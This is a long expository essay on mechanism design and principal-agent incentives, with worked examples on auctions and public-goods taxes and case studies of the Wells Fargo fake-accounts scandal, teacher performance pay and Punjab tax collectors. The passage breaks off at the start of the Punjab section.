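# Misaligned incentives in institutions and what mechanism design can do about them

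## Incentives, private information and the basic results of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies which rules would lead self-interested people to a good joint outcome when each of them knows things the rule-maker does not. It starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it, whereas most of economics takes an institution as given and predicts what people will do inside it.

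Mechanism design is relevant to institutional failure because institutions often reward people for acting against the institution's purpose. Inspectors take bribes from the firms they inspect. Regulators come to serve the industry they oversee at the public's expense, which economists call regulatory capture. Often people who are not unusually bad act this way because the rules reward it, and then replacing them without changing the rules does little.

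### Principals, agents and what the principal cannot see

A homeowner with a leaking roof hires a roofer. In the language of the field the homeowner is the principal, the party that wants something done, and the roofer is the agent, the party that does it and may want something else. The roofer has been up the ladder and knows whether the roof needs a patch or a full replacement, and what each would cost to do. That is private information. Once the work starts, the roofer may or may not seal every joint, and the homeowner on the ground cannot tell. That is hidden action. A leak the following winter is a sign of careless work, but an imperfect one, since a bad enough storm will get through a good roof. Each obvious way of paying has its own fault: an hourly rate rewards slowness, a fixed price rewards skimping, and a fee that depends on a dry ceiling makes the roofer bear the risk of the weather.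 (Economists also use two older terms from insurance, adverse selection for the trouble that private information causes and moral hazard for the trouble that hidden action causes.)

Hidden action causes losses even when the principal designs pay as well as possible. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives the example of a manager who needs 100 from investors for a project. If the manager works diligently, the project succeeds half the time and returns 240. If the manager abuses the position, it succeeds only a quarter of the time, and the manager pockets hidden benefits worth 30. The investors see only whether the project succeeds. Diligence raises the chance of success by one quarter, so a manager with no money at stake will choose it only if the reward for success is at least 30 ÷ ¼ = 120. That leaves the investors 120 when the project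 succeeds, or 60 on average, so they lose an average of 40 of the 100 they put in, even though the project is worth doing. They can profit only if the manager puts up more than 40 of personal wealth, to be forfeited if the project fails.

### What a mechanism is

A mechanism is a set of rules stating what participants may do or report, and what outcome and payments follow. Auctions, elections, tax schedules and employment contracts are all mechanisms. Formally, each participant $i$ has a type $\theta_i$, their private information, which is usually how much they value something. Each participant sends a message, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into a decision $d$ and a payment $t_i$ to each participant (negative if the participant pays). Participant $i$ ends up with $v_i(d, \theta_i) + t_i$, the value of the decision to them plus the payment. An equilibrium is a set of choices,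 one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

A direct mechanism is the simplest kind, in which participants only report their types, truthfully or not. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice when the others are honest too. It is strategy-proof if honesty is a best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Strategy-proofness is a much stronger property, because participants don't need any beliefs about each other. Some writers reserve "incentive-compatible" for this stronger property.

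Most problems add a participation constraint, which requires that nobody end up worse off by taking part than by staying out. In Myerson's example of the manager, investors who could ignore this constraint could make the project profitable without any stake from the manager. They would pay the manager nothing for success and threaten a punishment for failure equivalent to a loss of at least 120. Myerson remarked that this amounts to drafting an unwilling manager under threat of bodily harm.

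### Where the field came from

Mechanism design began with a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and others argued that a planned economy could match a market, and Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek denied it. The price theory of the day could not settle the debate because, as Myerson observed, proving that free markets allocate resources efficiently under certain conditions does not prove that a command economy would do worse. In 1945 Hayek proposed instead comparing institutions by how well they communicate the knowledge of wants and resources scattered among millions of people. Leonid Hurwicz developed this idea mathematically. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a rule attached, and in 1972 he took into account that people will send false messages when it suits them.

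Other economists had also worked on this problem. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no scheme could get people to pay the right amount for public goods such as clean air, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". William Vickrey analysed auctions in 1961. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 then surprised other economists with a scheme under which people do best by stating honestly what a public good is worth to them. Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed much of the general theory in the late 1970s. Vickrey shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1996, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared it in 2007.

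*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) traces the Soviet version of mechanism design, which Vladimir Burkov began in Moscow in 1969. Burkov's "fair play principle" was to give each subordinate the plan that would be best for them if their report were true, so that they had no reason to distort it. At first the Soviet and Western schools did not cite each other.

### An auction in which honesty is safe

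Vickrey's auction is a clear example of a strategy-proof mechanism. Bidders submit sealed bids for a single object, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the object is worth $v$ to a bidder, and let $b$ be the highest of the other bids. The bidder does not know $b$, but it is either above or below $v$.

- If $b$ is below $v$, an honest bid wins and earns $v - b$. Any other bid above $b$ wins at the same price, and any bid below $b$ loses and earns nothing.
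- If $b$ is above $v$, an honest bid loses and earns nothing. Any other bid below $b$ also loses, and any bid above $b$ wins at a price higher than the object is worth.
- If $b$ equals $v$, the bidder earns nothing either way.

Whatever the value of $b$, no bid does better than the bidder's true value, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy. This is because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay if they do. A truthful bidder also never loses money, so the participation constraint holds.

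If the winner pays their own bid instead, bidding one's true value is no longer the best strategy. The lecture chapter *Mechanism Design* gives an example with three bidders who value the item at 4, 5 and 7. If the third bidder bids 7, they win but gain nothing, while a bid of 6 also wins and leaves a profit of 1. Under Vickrey's rule, the same bidder bids 7, pays 5 and gains 2.

### The revelation principle

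A designer can combine rounds of bidding, bargaining, questionnaires, votes and appeals in countless ways. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which participants are asked only to report their private information, that produces the same outcomes and has honest reporting as an equilibrium.

The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which a participant of type $t$ sends the message $m(t)$. The designer builds a new mechanism that asks people only for their types, works out the message each reported type would have sent, and applies the old rules to those messages. A participant of type $t$ who falsely reports $t'$ gets exactly what sending $m(t')$ would have brought under the old rules. The participant could already have sent that message in the old mechanism and did at least as well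 by sending $m(t)$, so lying gains nothing.

A small bargaining problem from Myerson's lecture illustrates the construction. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a possible buyer, each with equal chance. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade if the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. This plan is not incentive-compatible. An owner with value 0 who reports it truthfully sells at 10 or 50, for an average of 30. By claiming 80, the same owner sells at 90 half the time, for an average of 45. In one equilibrium, the owner always claims 80 and the buyer tells the truth, so the object sells at 90 whenever the buyer values it at 100. In the equivalent honest mechanism, the mediator ignores the owner's report and offers the object to the buyer at 90. The outcomes are the same, and the owner has no reason to lie.

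The principle matters most for proving that something cannot be done. If no honest direct mechanism reaches a goal, then no procedure of any kind reaches it in equilibrium. (There is a technical condition, which Novikov spells out: each participant's message must depend only on that participant's own information. Where people know each other's types and act on the knowledge, truthfulness needs a separate argument.)

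However, it identifies only one good equilibrium and does not address the others. Myerson's halfway-price plan has two more. In one, the buyer always bluffs. In the other, both sides bluff so often that even the pair with the most to gain from trading, with values of 0 and 100, fail to trade 36% of the time. The problem can be far worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to the 2007 prize, cites a proof that one standard trading procedure has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best attainable result to no gains at all. Maskin asked when a designer can ensure that every equilibrium is a good one.

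The principle also needs a designer who follows the rules. Myerson's version has a "trustworthy central mediator" to whom each person reports in confidence, and the confidentiality matters as much as the trust. In the best plan he found for the two traders, the mediator recommends a price of 50 when the owner reports 0 and the buyer reports 100. When the owner reports 80 and the buyer reports 100, the mediator recommends a trade at 80 with probability 5/6, and otherwise no trade. An owner whose true value is 0 cannot gain by lying without knowing the buyer's report. But if the mediator reveals that the buyer reported 100, the same owner can expect about 67 from claiming 80 and only 50 from telling the truth.

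### A bridge for three residents

Clarke and Groves studied decisions that bind a whole group. Suppose a bridge would cost a town 90, and its three residents would pay 30 each. The bridge is worth 70 to the first resident, 20 to the second and 15 to the third. The total value of 105 exceeds the cost, so the town should build the bridge.

If the town asks residents for their values and builds whenever the total is at least 90, the residents have reason to lie. The second resident would pay 30 for something worth 20 to them, and could stop the project by reporting 0. The first could respond by claiming 90, which would get the project built whatever the others reported.

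Under the pivot mechanism, also known as the Clarke tax, a resident whose report changes the decision pays an additional tax equal to the net loss that change causes the others. After their cost shares, the second and third residents lose 10 and 15 from the bridge, so the town would not build it without the first resident. The first resident's report therefore costs the others 25, and the first resident pays a tax of 25. Neither of the others is pivotal, because the remaining two residents would still gain a total of 25 from building if the second were left out, and 30 if the third were.

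| Resident | Value | Cost share | Gain before tax | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 30 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Third | 15 | 30 | −15 | 0 | −15 |

The second resident would still like to stop the bridge, and could do so by reporting any value below 5, since the other two reports add up to 85. But that would make the second resident pivotal. The others would lose 25, so the tax would be 25, and the second resident would lose 25 instead of 10. Any report of 5 or more leaves both the decision and the second resident's tax unchanged. The first resident can't gain by lying either, since a report below 55 would stop the bridge and forfeit a gain of 15.

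The same argument works for any numbers. Under a Groves mechanism, the family to which the pivot mechanism belongs, each person's payoff equals the total value of the decision to everybody plus an amount that their own report cannot affect. The town picks the decision with the greatest total value according to the reports. If a lie changes the decision, it can only be to one with a smaller true total, which reduces the liar's payoff. Vickrey's auction is a special case. The winning bidder pays the second-highest bid, which is the value the runner-up loses by not getting the object.

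The second and third residents would have been better off with no bridge, so the scheme works only where the town can compel them to take part. The bridge creates a total gain of 15 but the tax takes 25 from the three residents, so together they end up 10 worse off than with no bridge, unless whoever receives the 25 spends it on something they value. Residents can also owe tax when nothing is built. *Mechanism Design* gives the example of a project costing 30 that the residents value at 4, 3 and 22. The total value is 1 less than the cost, so the project does not go ahead, but the first two residents still pay tax because each of them tipped the decision against the third.

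Giving the money back to the residents would remove their incentive to report honestly. Suppose the town divides the 25 equally, a little over 8 each. The first resident's tax is 60 minus the sum of the other two reports, so it rises when those reports fall. The second resident can therefore gain by reporting 6 instead of 20. The reports still add up to 91 and the town still builds, but the first resident's tax rises to 39 and the second resident's refund rises to 13.

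A more careful refund works in some settings, provided that each person's share depends only on what the others said. Suppose three people must decide who gets an object that nobody is selling, and they value it at 18, 21 and 24. Under Vickrey's rule, the winner would pay 21, all of which would leave the group. Under a variant due to Ruggiero Cavallo and Martin Bailey, the winner pays 7 to the person who values the object at 18 and 6 to the person who values it at 21, and only 2 leaves the group. No such refund improves the outcome for the bridge. Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) proved in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that when residents share the cost equally, any other Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit and collects less than the pivot mechanism in some cases must collect more in others.

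### What no mechanism can do

The trouble with the bridge tax reflects a general conflict between three properties that seem reasonable to ask for: the group always takes the decision with the greatest total value, honesty is always a best choice, and the payments balance, with no surplus or shortfall. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, if people's values could be anything, only Groves mechanisms have the first two properties. Those mechanisms do not in general have the third. The designer can choose between a surplus and a shortfall. The pivot mechanism leaves a surplus of 25. In another version, described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, each resident pays the cost of the bridge minus everyone else's reported value. The three residents would then pay 55, 5 and 0, each would come out ahead by 15, and the town would be 30 short.

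Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a mechanism in 1979 that takes efficient decisions and balances the budget if honesty only has to be best on average, given that others are honest. But some people, knowing their own values, would rather not take part. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone has a veto, the chance of funding a public project shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, where such decisions had to be unanimous. That is plausible, though many other things differed between the two countries.

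Voting is harder still, because there are usually no payments to adjust. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that when there are at least three options, any of which can win, and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. Under every other rule, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, as when a supporter of a hopeless candidate votes instead for a less-preferred one who could win.

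The ways around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem all assume limits on people's preferences. Groves mechanisms assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever the outcome. Deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools, assumes that each student cares only about their own place. A third approach works when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers outcomes nearer their own ideal. If three colleagues want the office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees and the rule picks the middle request, the one who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30. If the rule took the average, asking for 30 would raise the temperature from about 20.3 to 22.7 degrees, closer to what that colleague wants.

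Even with only one seller and one buyer, private information can prevent a worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983, following related work by Laffont and Maskin, that when each side's value is private and either one might be higher, no voluntary mechanism without an outside subsidy can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains the result with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. If both named honest prices, every worthwhile trade would happen. But if Erika asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only sales on which she would have made almost nothing, and she gets a better price on all the others. For the same reason,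 Peter bids less than the piano is worth to him.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the piano is worth $w$ to Erika and $v$ to Peter, there is an equilibrium in which she asks $\tfrac{2}{3}w + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and he bids $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$ over the range where trade can happen. His bid reaches her price only when $v - w$ is at least ¼. For example, if the piano is worth 0.5 to her and 0.7 to him, she asks about 0.58, he bids 0.55, and she keeps the piano even though he values it more. In total, 44% of the trades worth making fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other mechanism does better on average.

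The theorem covers only values that vary continuously over overlapping ranges. When there are just a few possible values, whether every worthwhile trade can happen may depend on who owns the object at the start. Suppose we swap the roles in Myerson's two-value example, so that the owner has value 20 or 100 and the buyer has value 0 or 80. The mediator can then post a price of 50, and every worthwhile trade goes through. As the number of participants increases, the losses also shrink towards zero for ordinary private goods, but they tend to grow for public goods. Still, if the state gives a licence to the wrong firm, the right firm may fail to buy it, for the same reason that Peter fails to get the piano. This undermines a common defence of careless allocation, which assumes that the right firm will just buy the licence.

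### What the results take for granted

Every theorem above depends on assumptions about the people involved and about whoever runs the rules.

One assumption is that people know their own preferences and that the mechanism does not change them. The first resident knows that the bridge is worth 70 to them, and being taxed changes neither that value nor what they feel they owe the neighbours.

People must also reason correctly. This is fairly easy in a second-price auction because one simple rule, bidding your true value, is right in every case, although a bidder still has to see why or trust someone who does. Erika's task is much harder because, to find her best price, she has to know how Peter's values are distributed and guess how he will shade his bid, while he makes the same guess about her.

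Side deals are a third danger. Strategy-proofness ensures that no one gains by lying alone, but it doesn't stop two people from gaining by lying together. In the bridge example, the second resident could report 45 instead of 20, which would cost the second resident nothing and cut the first resident's tax from 25 to 0. If the first resident privately paid the second 12 for doing this, the first would gain 13 and the second would gain 12. All three reports would still look ordinary to the town.

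The last assumption is that the operator is honest. If the top two sealed bids in Vickrey's second-price auction are 24 and 21, the seller can claim that the second-highest was 23, and the winner cannot check. A mechanism is credible if its operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways participants would not detect, so this auction is not credible when run in secret. Hurwicz, who founded the field, made the general point in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). An equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating, is self-enforcing only if people keep to the moves the rules allow and someone carries out the outcome the rules prescribe. In practice people can cheat, and so can the officials whose job is to stop them. A second layer of guards to watch the first would itself need watching, and no society has an endless supply of guards. Hurwicz still thought enforcement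 was possible, because some officials follow the rules for ethical reasons, and he thought well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

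## Wells Fargo: pay and job security tied to a sales count

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted customers who would stay for years and use what they bought. Managers could not easily observe this in a single branch on a single day, so they counted sales. Because the bank judged employees by how many products they sold, thousands of branch employees opened accounts, cards and online services between 2002 and 2016 for customers who had not asked for them.

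The idea behind the count was reasonable, because a household with a mortgage, a savings account and a credit card at one bank is less likely to leave. Wells Fargo called selling more products to existing customers "cross-selling" and reported the number of products per household to investors. The figure was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

### From head office to the branch

The fullest account of the system is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors produced with an outside law firm. The directors were partly judging their own board, but regulators later reached similar conclusions about the branches.

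Each year the leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set sales goals well above the previous year's. People in the division called these "50/50 plans", because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Regions passed the goals down to districts, branches and individual bankers. A daily report called the Motivator ranked managers by sales, and scorecards let bankers check their progress at any hour. Every January the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers lined up in costume, and each manager ran past them to a whiteboard to report the number of sales.

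Employees got credit toward their sales goals for selling a second checking account to someone who already had one. Regional managers asked for years that the bank remove these accounts from its bonus plans, but Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, did not agree to a pilot until 2016. Unwanted accounts also made the next year's goals harder to meet, because the bank measured growth from a total that included them.

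The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker could receive $250 for the quarter by averaging about 9 qualifying sales a day, $500 by averaging 11, or $800 by averaging 13. Thirteen sales a day over some 60 working days is nearly 800 sales, so the highest of these payments came to about a dollar a sale. Keeping the job was worth far more. Sales largely decided promotions and, after 2010, performance ratings, and many bankers believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. Witnesses told the directors that some bankers did lose their jobs for this reason, though the investigation could not establish how often.

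The directors' lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had left because of sales misconduct. These employees often blamed pressure to meet goals and seldom mentioned bonuses. Blaming pressure made them look better than admitting greed would have, but the explanation is believable because each sale earned them only a dollar in bonuses.

### How unauthorised accounts met the target

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, later brought cases against senior executives. The OCC's *Report and Recommendation* (2022), written by the administrative law judge who heard three of the cases, describes how branch staff "gamed" the sales count. The bank had set conditions meant to ensure that only real sales earned credit, and it surveyed customers to check on service. Employees found ways around each of these checks.

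| The bank's check | What employees did |
|---|---|
| A new account had to contain money, at one time $100 | Moved the customer's money in from another account, or briefly deposited their own ("simulated funding") |
| An online banking profile required an activated debit card | Ordered a card and made up a PIN |
| Bill payment counted only after a payment | Talked customers into a token payment |
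| Customers received satisfaction surveys | Entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses |

The bank also tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, and from 2010 it could cut district managers' incentive pay if the share fell too low. Managers then aimed for the minimum. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above the 87.5% guideline and warned of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

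As the goals rose, the share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and late 2013. Both trends reversed after the bank began to ease the goals in 2013. However, the bank also began monitoring sales more closely around then, so the timing alone does not prove that the goals were responsible.

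### Accounts, dismissals and penalties

The scandal became public through the press. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo's estimate for unauthorized accounts jumps 67%, to 3.5 million* (2017) reports that the newspaper's 2013 story led the city attorney to investigate the bank and, in 2015, to sue it. In September 2016 the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators for $185 million. Its board learned only then that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs over sales violations since January 2011.

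The usual estimate is 3.5 million suspect accounts. A contractor for Wells Fargo produced it by searching more than 165 million accounts, opened from 2009 to 2016, for suspicious patterns of use (Wells Fargo, 2017). The estimate probably includes some accounts that customers had wanted and then ignored, but it leaves out about 528,000 suspect enrolments in online bill payment. About 190,000 of the accounts incurred fees, so most of the harm took other forms, such as damaged credit scores and misused personal information.

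In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank admitted that top managers of the Community Bank had known of the practices as early as 2002. The board took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. Tolstedt also paid a $17 million penalty (regreport.info, *$17 million fine assessed against former head of Well Fargo's community bank*, 2023). By the time the OCC decided its last three cases in January 2025, eight other former executives, including Tolstedt, had paid a total of about $43 million (OCC, 2025).

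Probably the most painful sanction came in 2018, when the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and Anand, 2025) until the bank improved its governance and risk management. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Why the bank's own controls did not stop it

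The bank had investigators, risk officers, auditors and a human resources department, and its investigators understood the problem early. In August 2004 an investigations manager reported that employees felt they could not meet the goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Cheating cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager recommended reducing or abolishing the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their sales incentives. The chief auditor received the report, but Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

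Managers had their own reasons not to change the sales goals. Sales made up a third of the requirements for a district manager's incentive pay, and 20 to 25% at more senior regional levels. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, filed in January 2020, alleged that the five executives it charged had all profited from the sales model, partly because false accounts inflated the cross-sell figure and with it the share price. That last claim looks weak, because consultants for the directors found that removing every suspect account lowered the published figure by at most 0.04. But the same pressure also produced real sales, which the division's leaders were afraid to lose. The division's head of planning considered ten poor accounts acceptable if they brought in one good one.

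The division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, was supposed to challenge its leaders, but she reported to one of them, Tolstedt. She had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief risk officer, who relied on her for information. In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the Comptroller found that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the pay scheme and had falsely told examiners that nobody lost a job for missing sales goals. The Comptroller fined her $10 million and banned her from banking, but found that the case did not meet the legal test of personal financial gain. So her place in the hierarchy may explain her conduct better than her pay does.

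Auditors had more independence, but their reviews were too narrow. They rated the controls "Effective" because the bank detected violations and dismissed the people responsible. In 2012 they judged the bonus plans to be balanced after reading the plan documents, without interviewing bankers. Senior executives reasoned similarly about dismissals. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the division dismissed about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only those who had been caught, and the bank caught a similar share every year.

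### A model with two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an agent divides effort between a task that the principal can measure and one that the principal cannot. The agent earns a salary plus a fixed bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output, and will do a reasonable amount of both tasks for the salary alone. But effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, so a higher bonus gets the principal more of the measured task and less of the other.

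Suppose a banker on a plain salary puts 10 units of effort a day into selling and 10 into care, which means finding out what customers need and telling them when they need nothing. A unit of selling is worth $6 to the bank and a unit of care is worth $8. If the bank adds a bonus of $\alpha$ dollars per unit of selling, the banker adds $\alpha$ units of selling and drops $\alpha/2$ units of care. The extra strain is as bad for the banker as losing $\alpha^2/2$ dollars. (If $u$ and $v$ are the changes in selling and care, an effort cost of $\tfrac{2}{3}(u^2 + uv + v^2)$ produces this behaviour.) The bank must make up for the strain in total pay or the banker will leave, so the strain is a cost to the bank.

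| Bonus per unit of selling | Selling | Care | Value of selling | Value of care | Strain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $60 | $80 | $0 | $140 |
| $2 | 12 | 9 | $72 | $72 | $2 | $142 |
| $6 | 16 | 7 | $96 | $56 | $18 | $134 |

The best bonus is $2. If selling did not take effort away from care, the best bonus would be $6, the full value of a unit of selling. A bank that looked only at its sales figures would choose $6, see sales rise by 60%, and be worse off than if it had paid no bonus.

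More generally, let $p$ be the value of a unit of the measured task, $q$ the value of a unit of the unmeasured one, and $d$ the amount of the unmeasured task lost for each unit of the measured one gained. A bonus of $\alpha$ then adds $(p - dq)\alpha - \alpha^2/2$ to the total, which is greatest when $\alpha = p - dq$. In the example, if care were worth $12 a unit instead of $8, the best bonus would be zero and the bank should pay a plain salary. If the measure is also noisy and the banker dislikes risk, the best bonus falls further, to

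$$\alpha = \frac{p - dq}{1 + r\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $r$ is the strength of the banker's dislike of risk.

This helps explain why so many jobs pay a salary even when part of the work is easy to count. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for pay tied closely to results and another does the rest for a salary.

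Wells Fargo's scheme was harsher than the model's linear bonus. A banker one account short of the goal at closing time stood to gain far more from that account than from any earlier one. Bankers could also raise the count without selling anything, by opening false accounts, which took a few minutes each. The remedy was nevertheless close to the one the model implies. In October 2016 the bank abolished product sales goals in its branches. It then moved more of employees' pay into salary and based the remaining incentives on customer service.

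Two well-known sayings express the same worry less precisely. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. It comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, and is now a common warning about the rewards used to train AI systems. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collected examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

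### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmström and Milgrom also argued that bonuses for test scores might lead teachers to neglect students' curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests do not measure. Researchers have since studied such incentives in many school systems, with results that varied widely.

In Chicago the incentive was mostly a threat. From 1996 the city put elementary schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and held back pupils in certain grades who scored below a cut-off. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained improbable blocks of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more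 common after the stakes rose, mainly in low-scoring classrooms. When the city later retested a sample of classes under supervision, suspected classes lost much of their apparent gains, while other classes with large gains mostly kept theirs.

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, obtained a much better result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 300 rural government schools to individual bonuses, bonuses shared by a school's teachers, or no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point by which their pupils' average score improved beyond the first five points. Payments averaged about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. (A gain of 0.27 would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 61st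 percentile.)

Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, subjects that earned their teachers no bonus. When tasks compete, the model predicts the opposite. A child who reads better probably learns more science too, so $d$ may have been negative in these schools. Teachers also had time to spare, since they were absent about a quarter of the time. The bonuses did not reduce absence, but teachers reported giving more extra classes and practice tests. The researchers' partners ran the tests independently, and the questions covered understanding as well as routine exercises, which made cheating and drilling less rewarding than in Chicago.

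In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that prizes based on government exams in Kenya led to more exam-preparation sessions but did not improve teachers' attendance. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but the gains did not last.

### Ranking pupils against similar pupils

In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a scheme meant to remove some of these faults. Each pupil is compared with pupils elsewhere who started the year with similar scores. If a pupil finishes ahead of 60 of 100 such pupils, the teacher receives 60% of the maximum payment for that pupil. The scheme uses only rankings, so examiners can write a new test each year without making its scores comparable with the last one's, and teachers cannot drill pupils on familiar questions. Every pupil's rank counts equally, so teachers have no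 special reason to concentrate on those just below a pass mark. The total cost is predictable because one teacher's gain in rank is another's loss.

Barlevy and Neal proved that the scheme leads teachers to put efficient effort into all their pupils if the prize is the right size. The proof assumes that teachers compete without colluding and that the test covers what matters, since ranking cannot reward a skill that no test measures.

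Trials have given the scheme mixed support.

- In western China, Prashant Loyalka, Sean Sylvia and colleagues (2019), in *Pay by Design*, compared three ways of calculating bonuses across 216 schools. Pay for percentile worked better than bonuses for average scores or average gains, and pupils of all levels benefited.
- In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, found that simple payments for each skill a pupil mastered worked at least as well. The percentile scheme seemed to favour the strongest pupils.
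- In Uganda, Daniel Gilligan, Naureen Karachiwalla and colleagues (2022), in *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, found no overall gain in mathematics, but fewer pupils dropped out, especially in schools that had textbooks.

Complexity may explain the Tanzanian result. A teacher can see how to help a child who can't yet subtract, but it is harder to see how to raise that child's rank against unknown pupils in other schools.

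*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Clare Leaver, Owen Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in Rwanda of a contract that combined a percentile measure with teachers' attendance, lesson preparation and observed classroom practice. By the second year, pupils had gained about 0.2 standard deviations. The contract applied the model fairly directly, since it measured and rewarded some of the work that a test-score bonus would have left out.

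### When paying on a measure works

Strong incentives are safest when the measure covers most of what the principal wants, or when the same effort also improves the rest of the work. It must also be hard for the agent to raise the number by cheating. Tax revenue is easy to count, for example, but whether a bonus for tax collectors works well still depends on how they raise the revenue. The threat of dismissal can be a much stronger incentive than a bonus, as at Wells Fargo, so an employer who considers only bonuses will underestimate the temptation to cheat.

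Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) describes a case that meets these conditions. Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched its installers from hourly wages to a payment per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of that came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from the company attracting and keeping more productive installers. Installers had a reason to work carefully as well as fast, because a badly fitted windscreen soon leaks or breaks, and the company could trace it to the installer, who had to replace it without pay.

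## Property tax collectors in Punjab: bonuses that raised both revenue and bribes

Paying tax collectors according to what they collect is an old practice. States from the Roman Empire to the French monarchy sold the right to collect taxes to "tax farmers", who kept some or all of the money they brought in. In the nineteenth century some American states used well-rewarded "tax ferrets" to collect property taxes. These collectors were unpopular, and most governments now pay fixed salaries. But a salaried collector who lets a taxpayer off in return for a bribe loses no pay, and countries such as Brazil, Peru and Pakistan have begun to look again at rewarding collectors for the revenue they raise.

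Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax Farming Redux*, reported the first large field experiment on bonuses for tax collectors. Working with the government of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, they offered bonuses to randomly chosen officials across the whole urban property tax department. The bonuses raised both tax revenue and the usual size of a bribe.

### Who decides what a house owes

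The department divides the province's towns into "circles" of two to ten thousand properties. Each circle has a team of three: an inspector who sets assessments and sends out bills, a clerk who keeps the records, and a constable who helps in the field. All three earn low wages that depend on grade and length of service. Their supervisors can threaten to transfer them, but transfers often depend more on politics than on merit.

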